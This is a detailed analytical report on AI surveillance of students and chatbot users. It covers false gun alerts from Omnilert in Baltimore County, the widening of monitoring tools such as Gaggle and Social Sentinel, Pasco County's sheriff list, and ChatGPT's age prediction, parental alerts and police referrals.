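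For every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four led to a call the district considered necessary. The Banner reports that the district received thousands of alerts from 9,500 cameras.

The students conclude in their lawsuit that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives, which is a slight overstatement. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A school police officer's own pistol could also set off a correct alert that required no call. But those cases would have to be very common to lower that percentage much, and guns are so rare in schools that one would expect only a small share of alerts to be correct.

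According to the complaint, the software put the probability that Allen was holding a firearm at 90 percent. One error at that score doesn't show that the scores are unreliable, because a well-calibrated detector should be wrong in about one in ten such cases. But if the alerts that reach the district usually have scores that high, and fewer than one in 100 of them needs the police, the scores can't be close to real probabilities, and a principal who saw "90 percent" on her phone would be badly misled. Omnilert could settle the question by publishing the score of each past alert and what the object turned out to be.

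Human review of these alerts has an uneven record. Omnilert's reviewers discarded so many false flags that the district could hardly have used the system without them. But they also looked at Allen's bag and forwarded the alert. The district's three reviewers then correctly judged it a false alarm in about two minutes.

### Guns found and guns missed

Supporters of weapon detection can cite cases in which it found real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six firearms. In Baltimore County, the district and the police showed a county councilman, Julian Jones, cases in which Omnilert had "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but they have not said publicly what those cases were. If the district received 5,000 alerts, up to about 50 could have warranted a call to the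 police, and some of those might have involved a loaded gun.

Many parents would accept a fair number of false alerts to find six guns in a school. But we can't judge that figure without knowing how many alerts the system sent, how many guns it missed and how many of the six somebody would have noticed anyway.

Detectors sometimes miss guns. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert. An injured student sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. The suit also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much its software depends on lighting, distance, camera placement and whether the weapon is in view. The need for a visible weapon is a basic limitation, because a camera cannot detect a pistol in a backpack.

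Other types of detector have also failed. In October 2026 a student brought a loaded gun into Kalamazoo Central High School in Michigan. The district disputed the police report and said its weapon detection system did not go off (Escalante and White, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools*).

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried to find hidden weapons with Wi-Fi. It was among schools in about 15 districts due to pilot a detector called Wi-AI, according to Reese (2025), *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*. Its maker, CurvePoint, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and what they carry change the path of radio waves, and software looks for patterns that suggest a weapon.

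By November 2026 the school had switched off Wi-AI, CurvePoint's weapons detector. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI the school's main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

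Even at the 95 percent target, a school with 1,000 students would get about 50 false alerts every morning, if the target means being right about 95 percent of the people who walk in. Hempfield discovered the problem during a trial, will get its money back, and still has its previous walk-through detector. Baltimore County, by contrast, signed a three-year, $2.6 million contract and put Omnilert in all of its schools within about a year of introducing it.

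In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills that would require weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). A Georgia bill that had passed the state House would allow traditional metal detectors or wands, so schools could comply without using AI.

### Calling an alert back

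At Kenwood, the three people responsible for reviewing the alert judged it correctly in about two minutes, but armed officers still came. A more accurate detector or a cancellation that reached everyone would have prevented this.

A single recipient who doesn't learn that an alert was cancelled can still escalate it, so the risk of a needless call to the police grows with the number of recipients. Suppose reviewers cancel 3,000 false alerts, and each recipient mistakenly calls the police about one cancelled alert in 10,000. Three recipients would make about one needless call in total, and 15 would make four or five. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that all recipients use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

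A district could argue that the extra recipients are a safeguard. If reviewers mistakenly cancelled an alert about a real gun, a principal who took a second look might save lives. That is a good reason to let her challenge a cancellation, but she should have to know about the cancellation first. The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page from the civil rights group representing the students, proposes that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. In a real shooting, that rule could delay the response by valuable seconds. It would also work only if someone on the safety staff always answered the phone, which may be where Kenwood's system failed.

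Information also gets lost as an alert is passed on, so a doubtful alert can become a report of an armed person without anyone lying. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun, and its staff passed the alert on for review. The principal reported it to the school resource officer, who called the precinct. By the district's account, the first patrol officer was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out the camera, the uncertainty and the fact that three people had looked at the image and seen no gun.

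Once the police have an alert, the school can do little about it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the district loses control of alert notifications when law enforcement gets involved, which could create dangerous situations. Text monitoring has the same weakness. In Fairview, a teacher who knew the girls might have explained the joke, but by the end of the morning the matter had gone to the police and then to a court. In Polk County, a counsellor who learned that a worrying note was a song lyric could tell an officer, but she presumably could not cancel a psychiatric examination that had already begun.

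Monitoring software can flag a threat even if the student deletes it. Alexa Manganiotis, a student journalist at an arts school in West Palm Beach, told Lurye about two students who typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed's software had already flagged it, and "they were taken away like five minutes later," she said. A deleted threat can still be worth asking about, but the deletion is some evidence that the students had reconsidered, and an alert that contains only the original words omits that evidence.

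Omnilert now agrees that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled. It stressed this in a statement to TMZ (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026), in which it also apologised and said that what happened to the four students "should not have happened". The company added that the school had notified everyone who received the alert, which is true but did not help. A designer could have made the cancellation hard to miss, for example by displaying it across the image the principal was enlarging.

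The students' lawsuit accuses Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials of unconstitutional searches, negligence and false imprisonment, among other things. It alleges that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). But the district had a protocol, and its reviewers followed it. The stronger allegation is that the protocol did nothing to stop someone outside it from calling the police.

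Besides damages, the students want a court to bar the district and the police from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The Lawyers' Committee suggests procedures under which the dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would know when a call had started with AI. Officers would also need their own grounds for suspecting each person they stopped, including, in this case, the three boys who were only sitting near Allen.

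A less sensitive detector would cause fewer incidents like the one at Kenwood, but it would also miss more guns, as Omnilert allegedly did at Antioch. Passing on a correct cancellation doesn't carry that risk, because the reviewers have already established that there is no gun. The district has said it will adopt the inspector general's recommendations and has retrained its administrators. But even with a shorter list of recipients, a common app and training twice a year, a police dispatcher would still not see that the school had cancelled an alert.

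## How the purpose widens after purchase

At Kenwood, Omnilert was looking for guns, as the district had intended when it bought the system. Other systems end up doing things that nobody mentioned when the district signed the contract. This mission creep can change what a system is for, whom it monitors, where and when it monitors them, who receives the results, and what people later do with the data. One of these can change while the rest stay the same. For example, software that a school board approved to prevent suicides could keep scanning the same students at the same hours but start sending its alerts to the administrator who hands out detentions.

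### From safety to discipline

In 2022 the Center for Democracy & Technology asked 897 teachers at monitored schools what the monitoring had led to. Seventy-eight percent said the software had flagged students for violating disciplinary policy, but only 54 percent said their school had used it to refer students to a counsellor, therapist or social worker "for behavior-related interventions". The center's summary presents these figures under the heading "Starts with student safety but ends with discipline".

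The figures are weaker evidence about schools' priorities than that heading suggests. The 78 percent refers to flags, while the 54 percent refers to action staff took on a flag. As with the Center's other survey questions, teachers could answer yes on the basis of a single case. Students also break rules far more often than they have a crisis. Some teachers may have left out a student who saw a counsellor about suicidal thoughts because of the phrase "behavior-related".

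The survey also asked the same teachers how their schools use monitoring. Seventy percent chose finding out whether a student had violated disciplinary policy, 47 percent chose identifying a possible mental health crisis, and 45 percent chose identifying a student who needed urgent intervention to keep others safe. These answers are easier to compare, but the survey split safety into two options. Depending on how many teachers chose both, between 47 and 92 percent chose at least one, so safety could still be the more common purpose.

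Schools routinely use monitoring for discipline, but families prefer other uses. Among parents, 79 percent were comfortable with monitoring to identify urgent threats to others and 73 percent with monitoring for mental health crises. But 59 percent agreed that monitoring could do students long-term harm if schools used it for discipline or shared the results out of context. One parent said it "should be used for well-being and well-being only". Whether using monitoring for discipline is mission creep depends on what the district promised, since some districts openly buy these tools to keep students on task.

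Part of the explanation may be who gets the alerts. Where schools monitored for cheating and other academic violations, half of the teachers said they were responsible for following up, compared with 36 percent where schools monitored for mental health crises. Only 31 percent of teachers at monitored schools had received guidance on using the systems. A teacher without guidance will probably handle an alert the way she handles other misbehaviour.

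The software that the school district in Grand Rapids, Michigan, bought for safety mostly flagged minor misconduct. Herold (2019), in *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming*, found that Gaggle had flagged nearly 3,000 incidents there between August and February, and that more than 2,500 were minor violations, mostly swearing. One was a file called "Odyssey Essay" that contained the word "bastard". A public relations consultant for Gaggle had recommended the district to Education Week as a place where the company had helped prevent an attack. Police arrested the supposed attacker, a 15-year-old, and the district later expelled the student. The district's safety director, asked by Herold whether there had been a credible plan, said the student "took it as a joke".

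Since 1999, Gaggle's founder had been selling software that looked for swearing, so the profanity category was probably part of the product from the start. If so, the purpose widened at purchase, because a district that wanted to prevent shootings also got software that monitored swearing.

### Social Sentinel, from school shootings to protests

Social Sentinel scanned public social media posts for signs of violence and self-harm. The Brazosport school district in Texas, which had 12,300 students, paid $18,500 a year for it. In December 2018, Amanda Lafrenais, a 31-year-old who lived nearby, tweeted about her cats, "I would die for you." Social Sentinel flagged the tweet as a possible threat and alerted the superintendent, the district's police chief and two other officials.

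It was one of nearly 140 alerts that Brazosport received in the first eight months of that school year. According to Herold, others concerned the film *Shooter*, a women's basketball "shooting clinic" and someone's delight that their credit score was "shooting up". The software also flagged a post from one of the district's elementary schools telling parents about a lockdown drill. Herold doesn't say how many of the alerts were serious.

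Lafrenais was not a student and, as far as the reporting shows, had no connection to the schools. A tool that reads public posts often cannot tell who is a student, so Social Sentinel monitored posts from all users, including adults. Gary Margolis, who ran the company, said it was unfair to focus on false positives because any harm they did was small compared with the benefit of what the system caught. That is a reasonable defence of flagging the cat tweet, which seems to have taken four officials a minute each, but it is less persuasive when the person reading the posts is a police officer with an interest in what people are saying.

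Colleges bought the service too. The Dallas Morning News' *Tracked* (2022), an investigation with journalists at the University of California, Berkeley, identified at least 37 that had used it since 2015. At Kennesaw State University in Georgia, campus police used it at least three times in 2017 to monitor protests. Before a town hall with a US senator, an analyst spent days searching for posts by demonstrators and protest groups. A police briefing on the event named Marisa Pyle, a 19-year-old activist who attended another college and did not know about the monitoring. The analyst's job description included checking Social Sentinel for "crime, civil unrest, protests" and more.

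In 2018, police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used a keyword feature to follow protests over a Confederate statue. The records the university gave The Dallas Morning News showed the service being used only to monitor protests. The evidence from North Carolina A&T is less certain. A Social Sentinel employee suggested keywords related to a cheerleader's complaint that the college had mishandled her rape allegation, and the college's social media manager replied, "Yes, please add these in." The college denies monitoring the protests and says the company was trying to sell it something.

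The company said publicly that nobody could use the service to monitor protests. Yet its representatives told several universities that the service could help with "mitigating" and "forestalling" protests, and sent at least four of them a white paper on gathering intelligence about demonstrations. The company also sent the University of North Texas a suggested policy that banned monitoring protests unless they threatened public safety. None of the colleges that responded to the newspaper had rules specifically for the service.

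Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, called much of the investigation inaccurate, speculative or outdated. Its chief executive, J.P. Guilbault, said "the word protest is not even in our engines", but he would not discuss what happened before the purchase. His statement could be true of the current product without contradicting the 2017 emails.

Watching protests may not have been a new purpose for the company. Margolis traced the idea to a briefing in the mid-2000s, when he was a university police chief. A sergeant had learned from Facebook about some thefts, a sexual assault and a planned protest. But a student who had heard only that the software looked for people at risk of hurting themselves or others would have had no reason to expect it to watch protests. The Pulitzer Center, which supported the reporting, later raised the count to at least 38 colleges and said the investigation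 had found no evidence that an alert saved a student's life.

### Private phones and evenings

Monitoring can reach a student's private life without anyone deciding that it should. In Evergreen Public Schools, a district of 26,000 students in Washington State, Gaggle scanned the photos and videos on personal phones that students plugged into school computers. According to Herold, it flagged one student for pictures of himself smoking a bong and others for fights and nude images. Administrators notified parents, the police and the national centre that handles reports of child sexual abuse images. The law may have left them little choice about reporting the nude images, but it didn't require them to let the software scan students' photo libraries.

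Deliberate monitoring of personal devices also seems to be growing. In 2021, 16 percent of teachers told the Center for Democracy & Technology that their school monitored such devices, as THE Journal reported, and in 2022, 18 percent did. Laird and colleagues report 29 percent for 2024–25, but only among teachers at monitored schools. That is equivalent to about 26 percent of all teachers, still a substantial rise in three years.

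Monitoring outside school hours appears to have become less common. In 2022, 47 percent of teachers at monitored schools reported it, compared with 39 percent in 2024–25. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, and nearly all vendors still sell round-the-clock coverage. But if the decline is real, some districts have narrowed their monitoring, so widening is not inevitable.

In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 63 percent of students were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, but only 30 percent were comfortable with monitoring all the time. Among teachers, 77 percent thought schools responded effectively to alerts during the school day, compared with 60 percent after hours. In Evergreen, after one student wrote to another about a breakup, "Tomorrow it will all be over", the district sent police to the family's home in the middle of the night.

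### The sheriff's list in Pasco County

The Pasco County school district in Florida had an early warning system that tracked grades, attendance and behaviour. The system was meant to identify students at risk of failing, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County’s Predictive Policing Program*. In late 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office was using the same records to list children who might "fall into a life of crime".

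The office combined the school data with its own records and with the state's child-welfare database, which includes children's histories of abuse. It scored each child in 16 categories, from "on track" to "critical". A D on a report card, three absences in a quarter or having seen violence at home was enough to label a child "at risk". The final list had 420 names, from schools with more than 30,000 students, and nobody told the children or their parents.

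The sheriff's office said the list only helped deputies in schools offer mentoring and support, such as a programme in which deputies take children fishing. It said the list was also meant to find children at risk of self-harm, truancy or becoming victims. But the office's 82-page manual never mentioned those risks, described the children as likely criminals in five places, and urged school deputies to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, called the link between childhood trauma and crime "extremely weak" and said most of the children such a method picked out would never get into serious trouble.

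The Pasco system scored children using school and welfare files and didn't read students' messages. Alerts could be used the same way if a district kept them and shared them with the police. A counsellor would read an alert about a father's violence as a reason to help the child, but in Pasco it would have counted against the child. Twenty percent of the teachers in Laird and colleagues' survey said their school or district analyses student data to predict which students are more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence.

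The use of school records largely ended in May 2021. During a federal investigation into whether the sharing was legal, the district and the sheriff agreed that school deputies would lose access to student data, the Associated Press (2021) reported. A sheriff's analyst on the district's threat-assessment team kept access, and the sheriff's office could still get records in emergencies such as child abductions.

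A lawsuit ended the wider programme, in which deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people an algorithm had labelled "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. In one internal email, a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". In December 2024 the sheriff settled on the eve of trial, admitted that the programme had violated the Constitution in three ways, and promised never to resume it, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), a statement from the families' law firm. The settlement was $105,000 (101.5 Vibe, *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*).

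The sheriff's admissions concern what deputies did at people's homes, so they leave open whether the police may use a child's grades to predict crime. The Justice Department also reached a settlement with the school district over its treatment of disabled students. The settlement covers discipline, threat assessment and referrals to the police, but SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* notes that it "does not directly address" the sheriff's programme.

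### Immigration enforcement

The best-documented use of school surveillance for immigration enforcement involves licence-plate cameras, which record cars and don't scan anything students write. Flock Safety sells them to police departments, towns and schools. *Flock Cameras Now Have Their Eye On Students* (Wieland, 2026) reports that more than 100 public school systems and about 150 colleges have Flock cameras, and that some have since opted out.

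The 74's *ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026) analysed a month of search logs from the Alvin school district in Texas, which has eight of the cameras. Between December 2025 and early January 2026, more than 3,100 police agencies ran over 733,000 searches that included the district's cameras. Thirty of those agencies gave immigration-related reasons a total of 620 times. Several confirmed they had been helping federal immigration authorities, and a police lieutenant in Carrollton, Georgia, said his office would do so with "no questions asked".

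Most of these officers probably never thought about a school. A nationwide search automatically checks every camera whose owner shares data with the national network, and an officer in Mesquite, Texas, said there was no efficient way to exclude school districts. The logs therefore show that agencies searched Alvin's cameras, but not that the cameras found anyone. Some of the labels were wrong. One department blamed a "clerical error", and a single deputy in Indiana ran 238 of the 620 searches under a label that ended in "Test".

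The 74 found no evidence that school districts had run such searches or knew that others did. Alvin's settings appeared to stop its own officers from searching for immigration purposes, while letting officers from other states do so. In the Huffman district, near Houston, the campus police chief's administrative assistant had granted the US Border Patrol access to the cameras. Flock says that immigration agents cannot access its data directly and that customers decide what to share. But The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Flock cameras have aided immigration enforcement even where the customer had explicitly restricted sharing with immigration agencies.

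For software that scans what students write, the evidence is survey answers. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 6 to 7 percent of students and teachers at monitored schools said that immigration enforcement had contacted a student because of something the monitoring detected. Nobody seems to have published a documented case. The percentages are so small that careless answers could account for much of them, and they were about the same in 2023–24, before the Trump administration ended the policy that had kept most immigration enforcement away from schools.

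In the same survey, 17 percent of all teachers said their school had shared information such as grades, attendance and discipline records with immigration enforcement, a figure also unchanged from the year before. Woelfel and Laird (2025), in *Education Leaders’ Guide to Complying with Existing Student Privacy and Civil Rights*, cite it as a sign that some schools are taking part in enforcement. The figure would be alarming if accurate, but it concerns ordinary school records rather than alerts, and teachers may not know what the district office sends out.

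The Center's 2022 figure of 37 percent for after-hours alerts to law enforcement doesn't show that any alert went to immigration agents either. The answer those teachers chose grouped police with immigration enforcement, giving "local police department, immigration enforcement, etc." as examples.

CDT's *Unique Civil Rights Risks for Immigrant K-12 Students on the AI-Powered Campus* (2025) warns that monitoring has expanded schools' access to immigrant students' private information. The danger is plausible, since a student might easily use a school account to write to a friend about her parents' immigration papers, but what could happen to that message is so far hypothetical.

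### Why the systems grow

Adding a new kind of alert takes little work or money at first, because the vendor already has access to the accounts and may need only some new keywords or another label for the model. The Dallas Morning News found no evidence that Social Sentinel charged colleges extra for the list feature that some used to follow protests. The company's proposed contract with another university said that email monitoring was only for schools, but an employee told the university that the company could add it.

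The main burden of adding categories is the staff time they take later, which is easy to miss because each one adds only a little. Suppose each category takes a counsellor 10 minutes a week. Almost any category that might reveal a child in danger would seem worth that time. But twenty of them would take more than three hours of her week, and she would have to divide her attention between alerts about swearing and alerts about suicide.

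The risk of blame also discourages administrators from removing a category. If an administrator switches one off and a student is hurt a month later, there will be a record of her decision, but nobody will hold her responsible for the wasted hours or embarrassed students if she leaves it on. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a critic of these systems, told K-12 Dive that schools face "an incredible amount of pressure and urgency" to keep students safe.

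Vendors compete on how much they monitor. Amelia Vance, a privacy expert, summed up the industry's message to schools as "You're safer if you have us watching everything." Securly sold only a web filter when it launched in 2013. According to Herold, it added social media analysis in 2014, email scanning and reports to parents in 2016, and a search for signs of violence, a tip line and optional human review in 2017.

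Even a reluctant vendor may find it hard to resist expanding what it sells. Gaggle's Jeff Patterson said in 2019 that he had come to expect the company would offer social media monitoring, which five years earlier he would have considered too invasive to sell. "I know I would have rebelled against some of my own products," he said. The pressure to expand continues after the sale. Aldrete (2026), in *Clark County School District has tapped into Flock license plate reader cameras*, reports that emails about the Nevada district's use of the cameras show a push to keep adding features.

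Usually nobody is responsible for narrowing what the software flags. Evergreen did switch off Gaggle's filters for profanity and hate speech, but only after staff had struggled with the alerts, including repeated flags on a teenager's college essay about his difficult upbringing. That year, 84 percent of more than 9,000 flagged incidents were minor violations. A district could make such decisions routine by giving each category of alert an expiry date. Anyone who wanted to keep a category would then have to show the school board what it had found in the past year and how many false alarms it had caused.

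Audit logs are a poor substitute for that kind of review. Flock says its logs support accountability, but none of the law enforcement officials The 74 contacted said they used the logs to check whether searches were legitimate. Alvin's cameras alone were searched about 16 times a minute, day and night.

### Widening that people agreed to

Widening a system's purpose sometimes protects children better. A district that scans accounts only until 3 p.m. will miss a suicide note written at midnight, so its board might reasonably vote to extend the hours. In *Social Media Surveillance in Schools*, Burke and Bloss (2020) generally doubt the value of social media monitoring, but they cite a University of Chicago study of a programme that combined it with targeted help for students. Those students were less likely to be exposed to shootings outside school, had fewer suspensions and attended more often.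 Most of the benefit may have come from the help, though staff may have learned from the monitoring which students needed it.

An expansion should count as mission creep if the people who approved the original use did not knowingly approve the new one before it began. A definition that covered every expansion would be too broad to be useful.

The sheriff's list in Pasco County fails this test. The district had built its early warning system to find struggling students. Superintendent Kurt Browning and two high school principals told the Tampa Bay Times they didn't know the sheriff was using school data to identify possible criminals. Browning did not object when he found out. He pointed out that the district's agreement let the sheriff use the data for "official law enforcement purposes", which could be read as approval in advance. But if a phrase that broad counted as approval, almost nothing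 the police did with the records would be mission creep. A district that wants the test to work has to name the purposes, people, hours, recipients and data uses it is agreeing to, and vote again when one of them changes.

After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida lawmakers openly called for a system to combine records about students. The resulting Florida Schools Safety Portal brings together students' social media posts and data from the state's education, child-welfare, juvenile justice and law enforcement agencies. It draws on more sources than the sheriff did, and Burke and Bloss reported in 2020 that every public school in the state was using it.

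The portal may still be a bad idea. Black youth account for more than half of the arrests in the state's juvenile justice data, and Burke and Bloss warn that software trained on such records could treat Black students as a greater threat than others. Public approval doesn't resolve that objection, and the students whose records went into the portal had no vote. But their parents could find out that it existed and ask their legislators to change it. Parents in Pasco County could do neither, because the sheriff kept the list there secret.

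## Flags raised by chatbots and social platforms

School monitoring mostly covers accounts and devices that a school provides. When a teenager confides in a chatbot on her own phone, the company that runs it has to work out whether she is a minor, whether she is in danger, and whom, if anyone, to tell. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the chatbot young people mention most. It has more than a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families.

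### Guessing who is a child

Unlike a school, a chatbot company usually has only the birth date that a user typed in, so OpenAI estimates age with a model. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the model uses, including the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the birth date. It can also change, so an account may move into ChatGPT for Teens, the version for 13- to 17-year-olds, after months of adult use. If OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teen settings, according to its *Building towards age prediction*.

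An adult wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT can leave it by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. A teacher misclassified because she often asks about eighth-grade homework might still resent having to send either one.

The opposite error leaves a child with adult settings. Common Sense Media's testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Real teenagers might be easier to detect, because the testers were adults and their hours and habits may have suggested an adult user, but the system still missed a strong clue when they stated their age as 13.

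OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the promise doesn't cover error rates for age prediction. A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between misclassifying adults and missing minors. Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and the model recognises 90 percent of them but also classifies 5 percent of adults as minors. The teen version then has 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of its users are there by mistake, and 10,000 minors still have adult settings. Applying teen settings in doubtful cases leaves fewer minors with adult settings but puts more adults in the teen version.

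### What it takes to alert a parent

Even when OpenAI recognises that a user is a teenager, it can alert a parent only if the parent has linked an account to the teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small trained team reviews what it finds. If the team sees acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Parents cannot read the conversation. The company conceded that it "might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger" and said it preferred that to staying silent.

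Character.AI, another chatbot company, had introduced similar parental controls that March, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI has since extended its alerts to parents beyond self-harm to cover violence and eating disorders. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company also tells a linked parent if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and that it is working on alerts for temporary pauses. OpenAI may pause an account if ChatGPT ends several chats because the user seems fixated on violence. A teenager writing a long horror story could plausibly trigger a pause, and her parents would then get a message about violence.

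So far, missed alerts are better documented than false ones. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and had testers play four characters in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. The messages were explicit from the start, with one tester writing about needing "to make a plan to end it", but no parent account received an alert.

Two other accounts, which testers used for weeks, did produce alerts. Testers sent 990 prompts from the first, and psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. That account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The second account, tested after the teen version launched, produced two alerts from 251 crisis-level prompts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither of the second account's alerts gave the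 time of the conversation.

Sensitivity should be measured per account, because a parent needs only one timely alert. Both long-running accounts eventually triggered an alert, and none of the new accounts did. Measuring per prompt would misleadingly give a sensitivity of 0.5 percent, or four alerts from 792 serious prompts.

Common Sense Media's test doesn't establish its conclusion that alerts seem to depend on a history of troubling chats and not on how serious a single disclosure is. If the conclusion is right, the design is bad, because a girl who had used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a suicide plan without triggering an alert. But OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, so the delay probably doesn't explain every missing alert. The accounts with a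 long history had also been linked for longest, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. A better test would be to link a dozen accounts, use them only for homework for a week, and then disclose a crisis.

A faster system is possible, since similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes when Common Sense Media tested mental health apps designed for teenagers.

Even a very good detector would miss most children in crisis if few parents linked their accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 minors in the earlier example are in crisis, and the model treats 100 of them as adults. If 30 percent of the remaining 900 have a linked parent, 270 could produce an alert, and a system that catches 80 percent of those would send 216. Of the 784 children whose parents get no alert, 100 were treated as adults, 630 had no linked parent, and 54 were missed by the detector. The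 shares are invented, but better detection alone could not help the first two groups.

Adults mistaken for teenagers are unlikely to set off a parental alert, because no parent is linked to their account, but they do lose access to some information. Under rules that OpenAI announced in October 2026, teen accounts will get no practical information about weapons, even without any sign of violent intent. A 40-year-old hunter mistaken for a teenager would therefore get no answer to an ordinary practical question about weapons.

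### When the parent is the danger

Common Sense Media's test included a character named Amara, a 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. After asking for a plan to end her life, she wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now," and added that this might be fine.

The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure. But if the system had worked, it would presumably have told Amara's father. OpenAI says it shares only what a parent needs to keep the child safe, and the alerts the testers received were brief. According to one, a recent prompt "may be related to suicide or self-harm". Even that would be enough to reveal to Amara's father that she had been talking about her life at home, and he could demand to see the rest.

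The design uses "parent" as a proxy for "adult who will protect this child". This holds for most families, and a parent is usually the person best placed to lock away pills or sit up with a child overnight. Where it doesn't hold, a more accurate detector does more harm, because it reports more of the children who have good reason to fear being reported. The earlier cost formula assumes that alerting a parent helps a child who is in real danger. If telling this father would increase the danger, alerting him isn't justified, however likely it is that the child is at risk.

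A teenager has to accept the link, which gives her some protection. But an abusive father can insist that she accept, and the system notifies him if she later unlinks. A school counsellor who receives an alert can at least ask the girl about home before phoning anyone. OpenAI's reviewers could look for signs of abuse in the conversation, and Amara's messages were full of them. But the reviewers would also need someone other than the parent to contact.

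In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified about them. If teenagers could do the same, Amara could choose an aunt or a teacher, but another girl could choose the 25-year-old boyfriend who is exploiting her, so someone would have to check the choice. The company could also notify a child protection agency, though a visit from one can itself provoke a violent parent.

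### Referrals to the police

OpenAI's rules for contacting the police concern danger to other people. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and trained staff assess them in context, including any pattern over time. Staff escalate the more serious cases for deeper investigation, and the company notifies law enforcement if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This can apply even if the user hasn't stated a target, a method or a time. In 2025, the company said it was still working out when to call emergency services over a risk of suicide, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

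OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026, or about one for every five million of its billion weekly users. As Rijo notes, the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It also gave no figure for minors.

OpenAI cites the case of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer as evidence that its referrals are valuable. Over two months of chats, he had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the missing replies could matter a good deal, since a chatbot can suggest a role-play or steer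 a conversation.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two reports to the police within six weeks and says the company had published no threshold for either. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

Automated flags on social platforms can also lead to arrests. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story, which only selected people can see. Her lawyer, Shahar Pasch, told Lurye that Snapchat's automated software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours.

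This is her lawyer's account, and it doesn't include the wording of the joke or establish whether anyone at Snapchat read it before the company called. A stranger could reasonably take some jokes about school shootings seriously. But her comment reached the police even more directly than in Fairview, Tennessee, where the alert at least went through the girl's school. A social media company has no counsellor who knows the child and can ask her what she meant. It can ignore the comment, close the account or report her, and if it reports her, the police become responsible for finding out what she meant.

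### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content and had not told the police.

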